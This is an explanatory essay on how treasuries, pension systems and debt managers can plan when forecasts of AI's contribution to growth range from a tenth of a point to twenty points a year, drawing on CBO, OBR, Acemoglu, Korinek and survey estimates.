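# Public budgeting when forecasts of AI's effect on growth run from a tenth of a point to twenty per cent a year

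## What budgets, pension promises and bonds commit a government to

Nearly all of a government's decisions about how much to tax, spend and borrow depend on a forecast of economic growth, because a larger economy yields more tax and makes a given debt easier to carry. Economists now disagree about that forecast far more than usual. Published estimates of what artificial intelligence (AI) will add to yearly growth run from about a tenth of a percentage point to twenty points. Governments have to pass budgets, pay pensions and sell bonds before that disagreement is settled.

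### Who decides, and for how long

A treasury, or finance ministry, sets taxes and divides spending among departments. A pension system fixes what people will receive in old age and what they must pay in beforehand. A debt manager, usually an office attached to the treasury, sells bonds to borrow whatever taxes do not cover, and chooses how long each bond runs and whether its payments are fixed or move with inflation. These decisions differ widely in how long they last.

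| Commitment | Who makes it | How long it binds | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Treasury and parliament | One year | The next budget |
| Departmental spending limits | Treasury | Three or four years | A new spending review; raising a limit is far easier than cutting one |
| Fiscal target | Treasury | Three to five years | An announcement, and some loss of credibility |
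| State pension formula | Parliament | Until a later parliament changes it, though workers plan around it for decades | New legislation, usually with years of notice |
| Public employee's pension | Government, as employer | About sixty years | Renegotiation, which as a rule reaches only rights not yet earned |
| Thirty-year bond | Debt manager | Thirty years | Buying it back at the market price, or default |

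A government can change its annual budget more easily on paper than in practice. Britain's spending limits run to 2028–29 for day-to-day spending and to 2029–30 for investment, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's official budget forecaster. For later years the Treasury gives only an assumed total, which past governments have tended to raise when they came to share it out. Money that a treasury allocates because of a high growth forecast is therefore hard to take back.

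A fiscal target is a government's promise about its own borrowing or debt at some future date. Governments can easily change such targets. British governments had a rule of keeping debt at 40% of the economy until they dropped it in 2008. The present rule is that taxes should cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, shows how the expected first year of surplus has slipped. In October 2024 and again in March 2025 the OBR expected it in 2027–28. By November 2025 it expected the surplus a year later, and it now expects it in 2029–30. The government is still on course to meet its rule, but the surplus is now expected two years later than it was in October 2024.

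Pensions come in two kinds, which bind a government to different degrees. A government owes pensions to its own retired employees by contract, and the OBR counts these payments among the reasonably certain future flows of money. The OBR's population figures have life expectancy passing 86 by 2075, so a nurse whom the state hires at 25 in 2026 may draw a last payment in the late 2080s, after the OBR's fifty-year projections end. A growing public workforce therefore improves the accounts within the projection, because new employees pay contributions for decades before they draw a pension, and much of the cost falls after the last year shown.

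A state pension rests on legislation, which legislators can change. Since 2011 the British state pension has risen each April by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, a rule known as the triple lock. When earnings growth is weak, the pension rises relative to wages and the rule never reverses that gain, a ratchet that the Labour MP Torsten Bell describes in *The Future of the Triple Lock* (2026). At the end of September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a change to the rule. Miller (2026), in *How will the new triple lock work and what effects will it have?*, written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, welcomed it as a major reform. It takes effect only in 2030–31, because the governing party's 2024 manifesto promised to keep the old rule for the whole Parliament. The government had still only pledged to legislate in October, when the fact-checking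 charity Full Fact published *Has the government legislated to 'adjust' the state pension triple lock?* (2026). The formula was therefore open to change, though the government announced the change fifteen years after the rule was introduced and more than three years before the new one takes effect.

Bonds are the hardest of these commitments to undo. A government that sells a thirty-year bond for £100 at 5% owes £5 a year for thirty years and then the £100, however the economy performs. It can buy the bond back early, but only at the market price, so this doesn't avoid any loss. Inflation reduces the burden of a fixed payment only if lenders didn't foresee it, as CORE Econ's *Public debt*, an open-access economics text, points out. Lenders who expect inflation charge a higher interest rate to cover it.

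### Growth effects and level effects

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Nominal GDP counts it at current prices, and real GDP removes the effect of rising prices. Real GDP can grow because people work more hours in total or produce more per hour. The OBR expects almost no growth in Britain's workforce over the next fifty years as a whole, so nearly all growth in real GDP would have to come from higher output per hour.

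Output per hour grows through capital deepening and total factor productivity (TFP). Capital deepening means that each hour of work has more machinery, buildings and software behind it. TFP growth is the output growth left over after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it includes better technology, better management and some measurement error. AI could raise both, since data centres are capital and drafting contracts faster raises TFP. The two also reinforce each other. In one OBR scenario, TFP grows 0.3 points a year faster than expected. Firms respond by investing more, which adds another 0.1 points, and the extra 0.4 points a year leave the economy almost 17% larger after half a century.

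That scenario describes a growth effect, which raises the yearly growth rate for as long as it lasts. A level effect makes the economy larger once, and growth then returns to its old rate.

The size of AI's effect on growth matters because growth compounds. An economy of 100 that would grow by 2% a year without AI would reach 122 after ten years. An extra tenth of a point of growth each year would bring it to 123, and ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide that difference. One extra point would bring it to 134, and twenty extra points would bring it to 730, six times its size without AI.

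If AI instead makes the same economy 10% larger over ten years and then adds nothing more, the economy also stands at 134 at the end of the decade. Its growth rate over the decade was almost 3%, as it was with the permanent extra point, so a treasury could not tell the two cases apart from the figures. After thirty years the economy stands at 199 with the level effect and 243 with the growth effect, against 181 with no AI. The gap opens after the first decade, in years that long bonds and pension promises cover but annual budgets do not.

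### How growth enters the arithmetic of debt

The usual measure of a government's debt is the debt ratio, which is the debt divided by a year's GDP. Two things move it. The first is the primary balance: government revenue minus spending, leaving out interest. A positive balance is a primary surplus and a negative one a primary deficit. The second is the race between interest, which swells the debt, and growth, which swells the GDP beneath it. In symbols:

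d(t) = d(t−1) × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − p

Here d(t) is this year's debt ratio and d(t−1) last year's, r is the average interest rate on the government's debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and p is the primary balance as a share of GDP. The rates r and g must both be nominal or both be real. The formula follows from bookkeeping: interest multiplies last year's debt by (1 + r), growth multiplies last year's GDP by (1 + g), and a primary surplus then reduces the debt. *The Growth Dividend and Excess Interest* (Yagan 2024) gives the exact version, which has two further terms that are usually minor, one of them for changes in the cash the treasury holds.

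CORE Econ's example uses a debt of 100% of GDP, interest at 4%, growth at 3% and a primary deficit of 1% of GDP:

100 × 1.04 / 1.03 + 1 ≈ 102

With growth at 3% and interest at 4%, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by two points in a year, from 100% to 102%. If growth is 4% and interest 3%, the ratio stays at 100% with the same deficit before interest.

The difference r − g is the interest-growth gap. When it is negative, existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, and a government can run a modest primary deficit indefinitely without its debt ratio rising without limit. When it is positive, the government needs a primary surplus to keep the ratio from rising. In peacetime Britain, the gap reached ten percentage points in the early 1930s and fell below minus ten in the mid-1970s. The OBR puts its long-run average, excluding the world wars, between zero and half a point.

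The more a government owes, the more its debt ratio depends on the gap between growth and the interest rate. Yagan calculates that nominal growth of 4% takes about two points a year off a debt ratio of 50% and about four points off a ratio of 100%. Interest raises the ratio, also in proportion to the debt. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts federal debt at 101% of GDP and the primary deficit at 2.6% in its 2026 outlook. At those values, growth would have to exceed the interest rate by more than two and a half points to hold the ratio steady.

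In the formula, a change in g acts on the whole debt ratio at once, while r is an average over bonds sold in different years and changes only as new bonds replace maturing ones. British market rates are now above the average rate on existing debt. The OBR notes that this average will therefore keep rising as the government refinances, even if market rates stay where they are. Long bonds slow the change in r, whether rates are rising or falling. The formula also doesn't specify whether r and g move independently. If faster growth raised interest rates, a treasury would gain less from the growth than the arithmetic above suggests.

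### Why there has to be one number

Using the formula for any future year requires a value for g. Budget offices supply one in a baseline, an official projection that assumes present tax and spending policy continues. The CBO's baseline covers ten years, and the agency extends it to thirty. These baselines show how the budget would evolve under existing law, so that Congress can measure proposed changes against them. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* states that they "are not predictions".

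Forecasters have to interpret even "present policy". British law raises income tax thresholds in line with prices, though recent governments have frozen most of them. The OBR's fifty-year baseline instead raises them with earnings, on the ground that half a century of price indexation would increase the effective tax rate on incomes by roughly half, a change too large to count as leaving policy alone. In the United States, Congress has removed much of this discretion by writing most of the CBO's baseline rules into law.

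The case for a single central number rests mainly on budget procedure, not on confidence in the number. Congress uses the baseline to decide whether a bill breaks its budget rules, and the CBO builds its cost estimates on the same projection. Congress could not apply those rules to a cost estimate that ranged from ten billion to four hundred billion dollars. Without a common baseline, each bill's sponsor could pick whichever growth rate made it look cheap. Governments also need a single number when they divide spending among departments, because the shares have to add up to one total.

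Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a legal duty to judge whether the government is likely to meet its targets. To do so it must produce what the foreword to its October forecast calls "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes". Borrowing is especially hard to forecast because it is the difference between spending and revenue, each of which will exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast period. In the latest forecast the government meets its main target with £15 billion to spare, and the OBR puts the chance of meeting it at 56%. Since 2010 the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead forecasts and the eventual result has been £34 billion, more than twice that margin. Ministers still set taxes by the central forecast, and they have no obvious alternative.

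The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. This works tolerably well when people broadly agree on the range, and when errors are of a familiar size and fall on both sides. People do not agree on the range for AI's effect on growth, and almost no forecaster expects a figure halfway between a tenth of a point and twenty points.

Next year's budget will still include a growth forecast, but the treasury can change it the year after. It cannot in the same way revise the bonds it sells or the pension rights its employees earn in the meantime. A government therefore has to decide what to commit to now and what to leave open until it knows more.

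## How wide the forecasts are, and why

Estimates of AI's effect on growth use different units. Some give a total over ten years, some give a yearly rate, and others give the economy's whole growth rate, including AI's contribution. They also differ in whether they measure total factor productivity, output per hour or GDP. A fair comparison requires converting each estimate to extra percentage points of growth a year, and separating predictions from calculations of what would follow if AI reached some stated level.

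### The forecasts on one scale

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, gathered fourteen estimates that economists, banks and research groups published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who predicts that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to allow for the investment that follows them, which would turn Acemoglu's figure into roughly a tenth of a point of growth a year.

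In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the effects of federal policy, Arnon (2025) projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. This adds an average of 0.15 points a year to growth. The yearly contribution starts at 0.01 points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032 and then fades. A little under 0.04 points remains permanently, because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster than the rest and will make up more of the economy. Almost all of the projected gain is therefore a level effect, meaning a larger economy without permanently faster growth.

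The CBO gives wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth in its 2026 baseline. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts AI's contribution at 0.1 percentage points a year up to 2036, within total growth of 1.8%. The CBO's previous outlook projected growth of 1.6% and did not highlight AI, according to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from Third Way, another think tank. The official American budget projection is therefore very close to Acemoglu's estimate.

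In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios in which AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour over a decade in countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The gains are up to 50% smaller in some other G7 countries. In 2023 Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated that AI would add about 1.5 points a year in the United States over ten years, starting once businesses have widely adopted it. Its economists noted that past productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough behind them. A treasury therefore cannot enter the 1.5 points in any particular year's budget. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek described a more favourable case in 2023, which works out at 2.8 points a year.

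The highest growth figures come from models in which AI does nearly all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, simulates an economy in which machines could eventually perform every task that people do, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means here. If full automation takes twenty years, growth reaches about 18% a year. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some work always remains for people and growth does not take off in this way. *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation tool built by Epoch AI, a research group. At the tool's default settings, world economic growth reaches 30% a year by 2035, though Ege Erdil, the paper's lead author, has written that he does not predict 30% growth over the next ten years.

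| Source | Extra growth a year, in points | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP), about 0.1 (GDP) | Prediction for ten years, meant as an upper limit |
| CBO | 0.1 (TFP) | Assumption inside an official baseline |
| Arnon | 0.15 on average to 2035 | Projection, with a warning that the data are thin |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 (output per hour) | Range of scenarios for ten years |
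| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (output per hour) | Conditional on widespread adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Illustrative scenario |
| Korinek and Suh | About 16 | Conditional on full automation within twenty years |
| Epoch AI | About 27 | Simulation at default settings |

The last two rows exclude the growth that would probably happen anyway, about 2% a year in a rich country and 3% for the world. Cunningham's table lists the full 18% and 30%, as though all of it were extra.

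From a tenth of a point to twenty points is a 200-fold range. Dividing Epoch's 30 per cent by Arnon's 0.04 of a point gives more than 700-fold, but 0.04 is only what remains after the main effect has passed, and 30 includes ordinary growth. It is fairer to compare Acemoglu's tenth of a point with Epoch's 27 points, which exclude ordinary growth, and that gives 270-fold. A magazine article, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), describes Acemoglu and Korinek as only 25-fold apart, but that figure comes from dividing Korinek's yearly rate of 18 by Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71. With both in yearly terms, the gap is about 160-fold.

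The low end of the range is Acemoglu's forecast for the next ten years, while the high end is Korinek and Suh's estimate of what would happen if machines learned to do everything, so both could be right.

### How Acemoglu reaches 0.7%

Acemoglu's method rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem. When part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. He needs four inputs:

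gain in TFP = share of work AI could do × part of it worth handing to AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with $20 of work in every $100 of output, and that handing the work to AI would pay in 23% of those cases, which leaves $4.60. He puts the saving in labour cost at 27%. The published total implies that labour makes up about 57% of the cost of this work, so total cost falls by about 15% and the economy saves 71 cents. He then lowers the estimate from 0.71% to 0.53%, because the trials that measured the savings mostly involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

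Each input is open to challenge. Acemoglu and Arnon both used Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do 90% or more. Arnon also counted those of which it could do 50% to 90%, which he thinks Acemoglu left out by misreading the scores. That change and a smaller one in the weights raise the share of work AI could do from 20% to 40%.

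| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could help with | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Part of it worth handing to AI | 23% | 23% | All |
| Work affected | 4.6% | Just under 10%, rising to about 15% | 60% |
| Saving on that work | 27% of labour cost | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 30% more output per worker |
| Gain after about ten years | 0.71% | 1.5% | 18%, plus one point of yearly growth |

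The 23% figure comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated how much visual work firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Acemoglu and Arnon both apply it to all the work that language models could do. Applying it to Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's calculation would cut their 18% to about 4%, or 0.4 points a year, the bottom of the OECD's range. The 23% should rise if the price of AI falls.

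### What three points and twenty points would require

Three extra points of growth a year for ten years would make the economy about a third larger than it would otherwise be. To produce that, after allowing for extra investment, AI would have to raise TFP directly by a little over 20%. If AI reached all cognitive work, which Baily and his co-authors put at 60% of the economy, it would have to cut the cost of that work by about 35%. The trials Arnon collected found gains of roughly 10% to 55%, averaging around 25%, so a 35% saving is high but not outlandish. The required spread is more demanding, because AI would have to affect thirteen times as much work as Acemoglu expects within ten years.

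Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek need less growth from cost savings because they add a second source. Their 18% is a level effect, but they also assume that better tools for scientists and engineers speed up innovation, which permanently raises the growth rate by one percentage point.

No set of inputs gets Acemoglu's formula to twenty points a year. If AI did all the work that people now do, at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57%. Extra investment might raise that to about 85%, or a little more than six points a year over a decade. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it is a poor guide to a change this large. The models that reach 15% or 20% use a different mechanism.

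In an ordinary economy, investment runs into a shortage of workers. A second machine is worth less than the first if nobody is free to operate it. Full automation removes that limit, since machines can then build and run more machines. Growth in such an economy depends on how fast it accumulates capital:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

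If an economy invests half its output, produces 50 cents a year for each dollar of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 20% a year. Rich countries today invest roughly a fifth of their output and produce perhaps 30 cents a year for each dollar of capital, which would give growth of 1%. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if people also invest far more, or if the new machines are much more productive than existing capital.

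Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theoretical literature and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the increase but might not cause it alone. Korinek and Suh add that resources nobody can reproduce, such as land, may become the new bottleneck.

Epoch's GATE adds the investment decision to this mechanism. Money spent on chips and research buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into chips. The model includes the cost of expanding capacity quickly, but it leaves out shortages of training data and treats the list of tasks in the economy as fixed. A single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time, and in the basic version the planner has perfect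 foresight. This planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Epoch estimates that five of the largest American technology companies spent $448 billion that year on capital of every kind, less than a fiftieth as much. The 30% figure describes what an economy could do if it invested as heavily in AI as the planner would, and no economy was close to doing so in 2025.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, provides the clearest evidence that most of the range comes from inputs rather than methods. It runs three sets of assumptions through one model of the American economy. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI if change is modest, 8.3% higher if it is substantial and 32% higher if it is extreme. In the extreme scenario, the economy is by then growing at 15% a year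 and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek is also an author of the 2.8-point and 18% calculations in the table above, so he has published figures across most of the range without changing his view of how economies work.

### Tasks, adoption and research

The inputs differ because forecasters disagree on three questions set out in AI Frontiers: what AI can do, how fast the economy can absorb it, and whether it can do research.

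Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard. An easy task, such as computing a tax return, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's circumstances, and the doctor may not learn for months whether the diagnosis was right. Acemoglu thinks AI can do little better than imitate the average practitioner at such work, because it has no clear signal to learn from. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI climbs as computing power grows, so it reaches the hard tasks later. If Acemoglu is right, the share of work affected stops rising at some modest level, but if Korinek is right, any figure for that share describes only the year in which someone measured it. The ratings that Acemoglu and Arnon used date from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and most of the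 cost-saving estimates come from trials of tools from about the same period.

Goldman Sachs and the OECD make different assumptions about adoption. The OECD's economists expect sectors such as health care and education to change slowly, and their model includes an effect that the economist William Baumol described. As AI makes some goods cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services that AI has not made cheaper, which holds down average growth. Goldman's economists compare AI with electricity and the personal computer, and expect firms to invest once they see returns. There is some historical evidence for both views. Arnon found that between 40% and 50% of workers were using each major workplace technology ten years after its launch, and generative AI has started a little faster, with 26% of American workers using it in late 2024. But workers can use a tool before businesses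 reorganise around it, and Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity. A ten-year delay matters as much to a treasury as a halving of the eventual gain, because it moves the revenue beyond the period the budget covers.

Research matters most to the long-run growth rate. Economists commonly find that new ideas get harder to discover as knowledge accumulates, so a country needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same pace. If AI gives research a single large push, output ends up higher but its long-run growth rate does not. Growth keeps accelerating only if the number of effective researchers keeps rising quickly, which could happen if AI systems did the research and firms could add more of them by buying chips. Korinek, Jones and colleagues found that AI's contribution to research would raise output per hour by well under 1% by 2030,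 even in their extreme scenario, because laboratories still depend on physical work that their model does not automate. They think this estimate is probably too low, since the model also leaves out some ways better research would speed up automation. Arnon's projection excludes any effect on innovation.

### What economists expect

Published models overrepresent people with strong views. To get a broader sample for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) invited 4,866 experts, between October 2025 and February 2026, to forecast the American economy. Their final sample had 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes. They added 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were younger, more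 often European and less published than those invited, but correcting for experience and location changed the growth forecasts only moderately.

Each person gave an overall forecast and then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely firms use it.

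| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Their median forecast for annual growth to 2029 was 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Their forecasts therefore imply that an AI that outperforms people at most things would add about 1.3 percentage points more to annual growth than one that helps with literature reviews. That difference is close to Goldman's estimate and far from Korinek and Suh's.

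*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, lists the economists' written reasons for expecting so little: slow adoption, an ageing population, trade conflict, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed beside each question. The economists were less certain than their median forecasts suggest. They typically thought there was an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7% if AI progressed rapidly.

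Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree about AI, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance, or spread, of economists' forecasts for growth to 2029. Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounted for 78.7% of the variance, and their uncertainty about which scenario would occur accounted for another 4.9%. The rest was disagreement between economists. Differences over how a given level of AI would affect growth made up 16.1%, and differences over how far AI would advance made up 0.3%.

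The paper acknowledges a weakness in that result. Two economists who answered for the rapid scenario may have pictured quite different AI systems, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham was also comparing a different group, which included modellers who assume that AI will do all work, and no scenario in the survey goes that far. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt that better AI will settle the matter. A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher odds than the main survey did, but its growth forecasts were almost the same.

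### What the evidence shows so far

AI's capabilities are growing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put this length at around one hour for the best model of March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since, but even at the old pace the length would have reached eight hours by the end of 2026 and would reach forty hours in 2028. Those are roughly the lengths of programming job in the survey's slow and moderate scenarios for 2030. METR requires success only half the time, whereas the survey requires AI to be as reliable as a person, and METR's tasks are little evidence about robots. Still, a forecaster answering the survey today would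 have good reason to put less weight on slow progress.

Growth statistics do not show anything comparable. American productivity rose by 1.8% a year over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (May 2026). A Yale team's scenario, based on expert forecasts of this kind, used 2.5% a year for the next five years. AI Frontiers reported the same month that, according to Census Bureau data, fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI, even though a quarter of workers were already using it in 2024. Many people probably use AI on their own initiative in firms that have not reorganised around it, and that kind of use is hard to find in output data.

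Official statistics could not show a small effect of AI on growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that real growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. With a range that wide, an extra tenth of a point would be undetectable, and an extra half point would take several years to detect. Growth of 15% would be obvious within months, so present data rule out only the claim that explosive growth has already begun. Korinek, Jones and colleagues also read the statistics as consistent with either a modest effect or the early part of an extreme one.

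A growth forecast can be credible as a prediction, meaning that informed people expect it and can defend its inputs. Forecasts that meet this standard run from about a tenth of a point to one or two points a year, with AI experts going somewhat higher for the 2040s. The low end looks weaker than it did in 2024 because it relies on what AI could do and cost then. A forecast can also be credible as a possibility, meaning that its mechanism is coherent and no evidence rules it out. Forecasts of fifteen or twenty points meet only this looser standard. In a 2024 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Their estimate leaves the date open, and that condition has not been met.

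Waiting for better data will not help with the next few budgets. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' model, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a treasury setting its plans in 2027 would see nearly the same growth figures in all three.

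## How faster growth reaches the budget

If an economy grows faster while the government leaves its tax and spending rules alone, the budget improves by an amount called the growth dividend. In a detailed American estimate, most of this dividend comes from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, though public discussion usually attributes it to extra tax revenue.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) begins with a scenario in which AI benefits everyone in proportion to their present income. In this scenario, total factor productivity in businesses outside farming grows by 1.6% a year for thirty years, instead of the 1.1% the CBO projects. These businesses make up about three quarters of the economy, so the direct effect is to raise GDP growth by 0.38 points a year. Firms also invest more, and the economy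 is 5% larger than it would otherwise be after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty.

That averages about half a point a year, near the bottom of the OECD's range. It is in addition to the 0.1 points the CBO already allows for AI. If Acemoglu's estimate is right, the CBO's baseline already includes the whole gain from AI.

In that baseline, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, by CRFB, a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives figures of 108% for 2030 and 129% for 2040. By 2056 the government spends 27.9% of GDP and raises 18.8%. With half a point of extra growth for thirty years, debt reaches 136% of GDP in 2056. That removes about half of the projected increase, but the debt ratio is still a third higher than it is now.

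| Channel | Effect on the US debt ratio after thirty years, in points |
|---|---|
| Non-interest spending falls relative to GDP | −30 |
| Revenue rises relative to GDP | −2 |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, less the cost of higher interest rates | −7 |
| Total | −39 |

### Revenue and spending

Federal income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, and its bracket thresholds rise with prices or not at all. When real incomes grow, more income is taxed at the higher rates, but the effect on revenue is small. The CBO estimates that an extra half point of total factor productivity growth would raise revenue by 0.14% of GDP after three decades.

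An economy that is 16% larger yields at least 16% more tax. But if tax and spending both rose by 16%, the deficit would too, and would stay the same share of GDP. Extra tax lowers the debt ratio only to the extent that the government doesn't spend it. The 30 points in the table measure how much it leaves unspent.

The law imposes some of that restraint. Social Security, the federal pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on past wages and then raises it only with prices, so faster growth doesn't raise the benefits of people who have already retired. Medicaid and a related programme for children insure people on low incomes, and faster growth lifts some families above the income limit.

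The rest comes from the CBO's methods. In its tests of faster growth, the agency leaves spending on Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, unchanged for ten years. After that, spending per person rises with GDP per person plus an allowance for medical costs. It also assumes that faster growth has no effect on food assistance, veterans' benefits and most smaller benefit programmes.

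The CBO makes the same assumption about discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which pays for defence, research, transport and much else. Dynan and colleagues find this implausible over thirty years, so they assume it rises with prices for a decade and then, after a five-year transition, with GDP. Even so, discretionary spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Under the CBO's method, it would fall to 4.0%.

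### Old debt and interest rates

Faster growth shrinks a government's existing debt relative to GDP, because the number of dollars it already owes stays the same. A debt equal to 101% of today's GDP would equal 87% of GDP if GDP were 16% larger. Higher interest rates would work against this gain, because the government pays them on new borrowing and on old bonds as it replaces them. The CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does.

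Dynan and colleagues estimate that faster growth and the higher interest rates it brings would together lower the debt ratio by 7 points. If interest rates did not move, the ratio would be a further 12 points lower. Higher rates therefore cancel more than half of the effect of growth on existing debt. Rates could rise less if an AI boom drew in foreign capital, or more if data centres and power stations competed for the same savings.

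The Trump administration's budget assumes real growth of 3% a year and lower interest rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). With higher tariffs as well, the administration projects that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling. On the CBO's view of interest rates, faster growth makes the assumption of lower rates harder to defend.

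According to EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026), the CBO estimates that interest rates 1.5 points above the baseline until 2036 would add $6 trillion to deficits. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, simulates the effect of a large AI productivity gain on the federal budget over ten years. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion and notes that longer lives, a smaller workforce and an AI arms race could offset some of it. If the cost of higher rates is roughly proportional to the increase, rates a little over half a point above the baseline would cost as much as the AI gain saves.

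At the low end of the AI forecasts, faster growth would improve the budget only slightly over ten years. CBO calculated in the 2024 edition of *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* that productivity growth a tenth of a point slower would add $304 billion to deficits over a decade, about 1.5% of the total. Growth a tenth of a point faster should save a similar amount. By comparison, tariff policy alone left a $200 billion gap in the 2026 budget, the New Jersey outlet NJTODAY.NET reported in *CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm* (2026).

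### Whether the dividend is real

The growth dividend is defined with policy unchanged, but it is hard to say what unchanged policy means over thirty years. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario, retired people's incomes fall behind workers' incomes. Some poorer families lose their health insurance because their earnings rise in step with everyone else's. Defence and research spending shrinks relative to the private economy, and taxpayers move into higher brackets. All of this follows from present law or the CBO's methods, but Dynan and colleagues ask whether most people would see it as a continuation of the status quo.

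Federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades. Neither has non-defence discretionary spending, nor spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes. Defence spending has shown none over three decades. The economy grew a great deal in those years, and Congress let spending in these categories grow with it. This history suggests that spending would also rise with faster growth in future. Dynan and colleagues conclude that the budget improvement from faster growth may prove "at least partly illusory".

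When faster growth raises private wages, a government also has to pay more for the same service, because it competes with private employers for nurses, engineers and soldiers.

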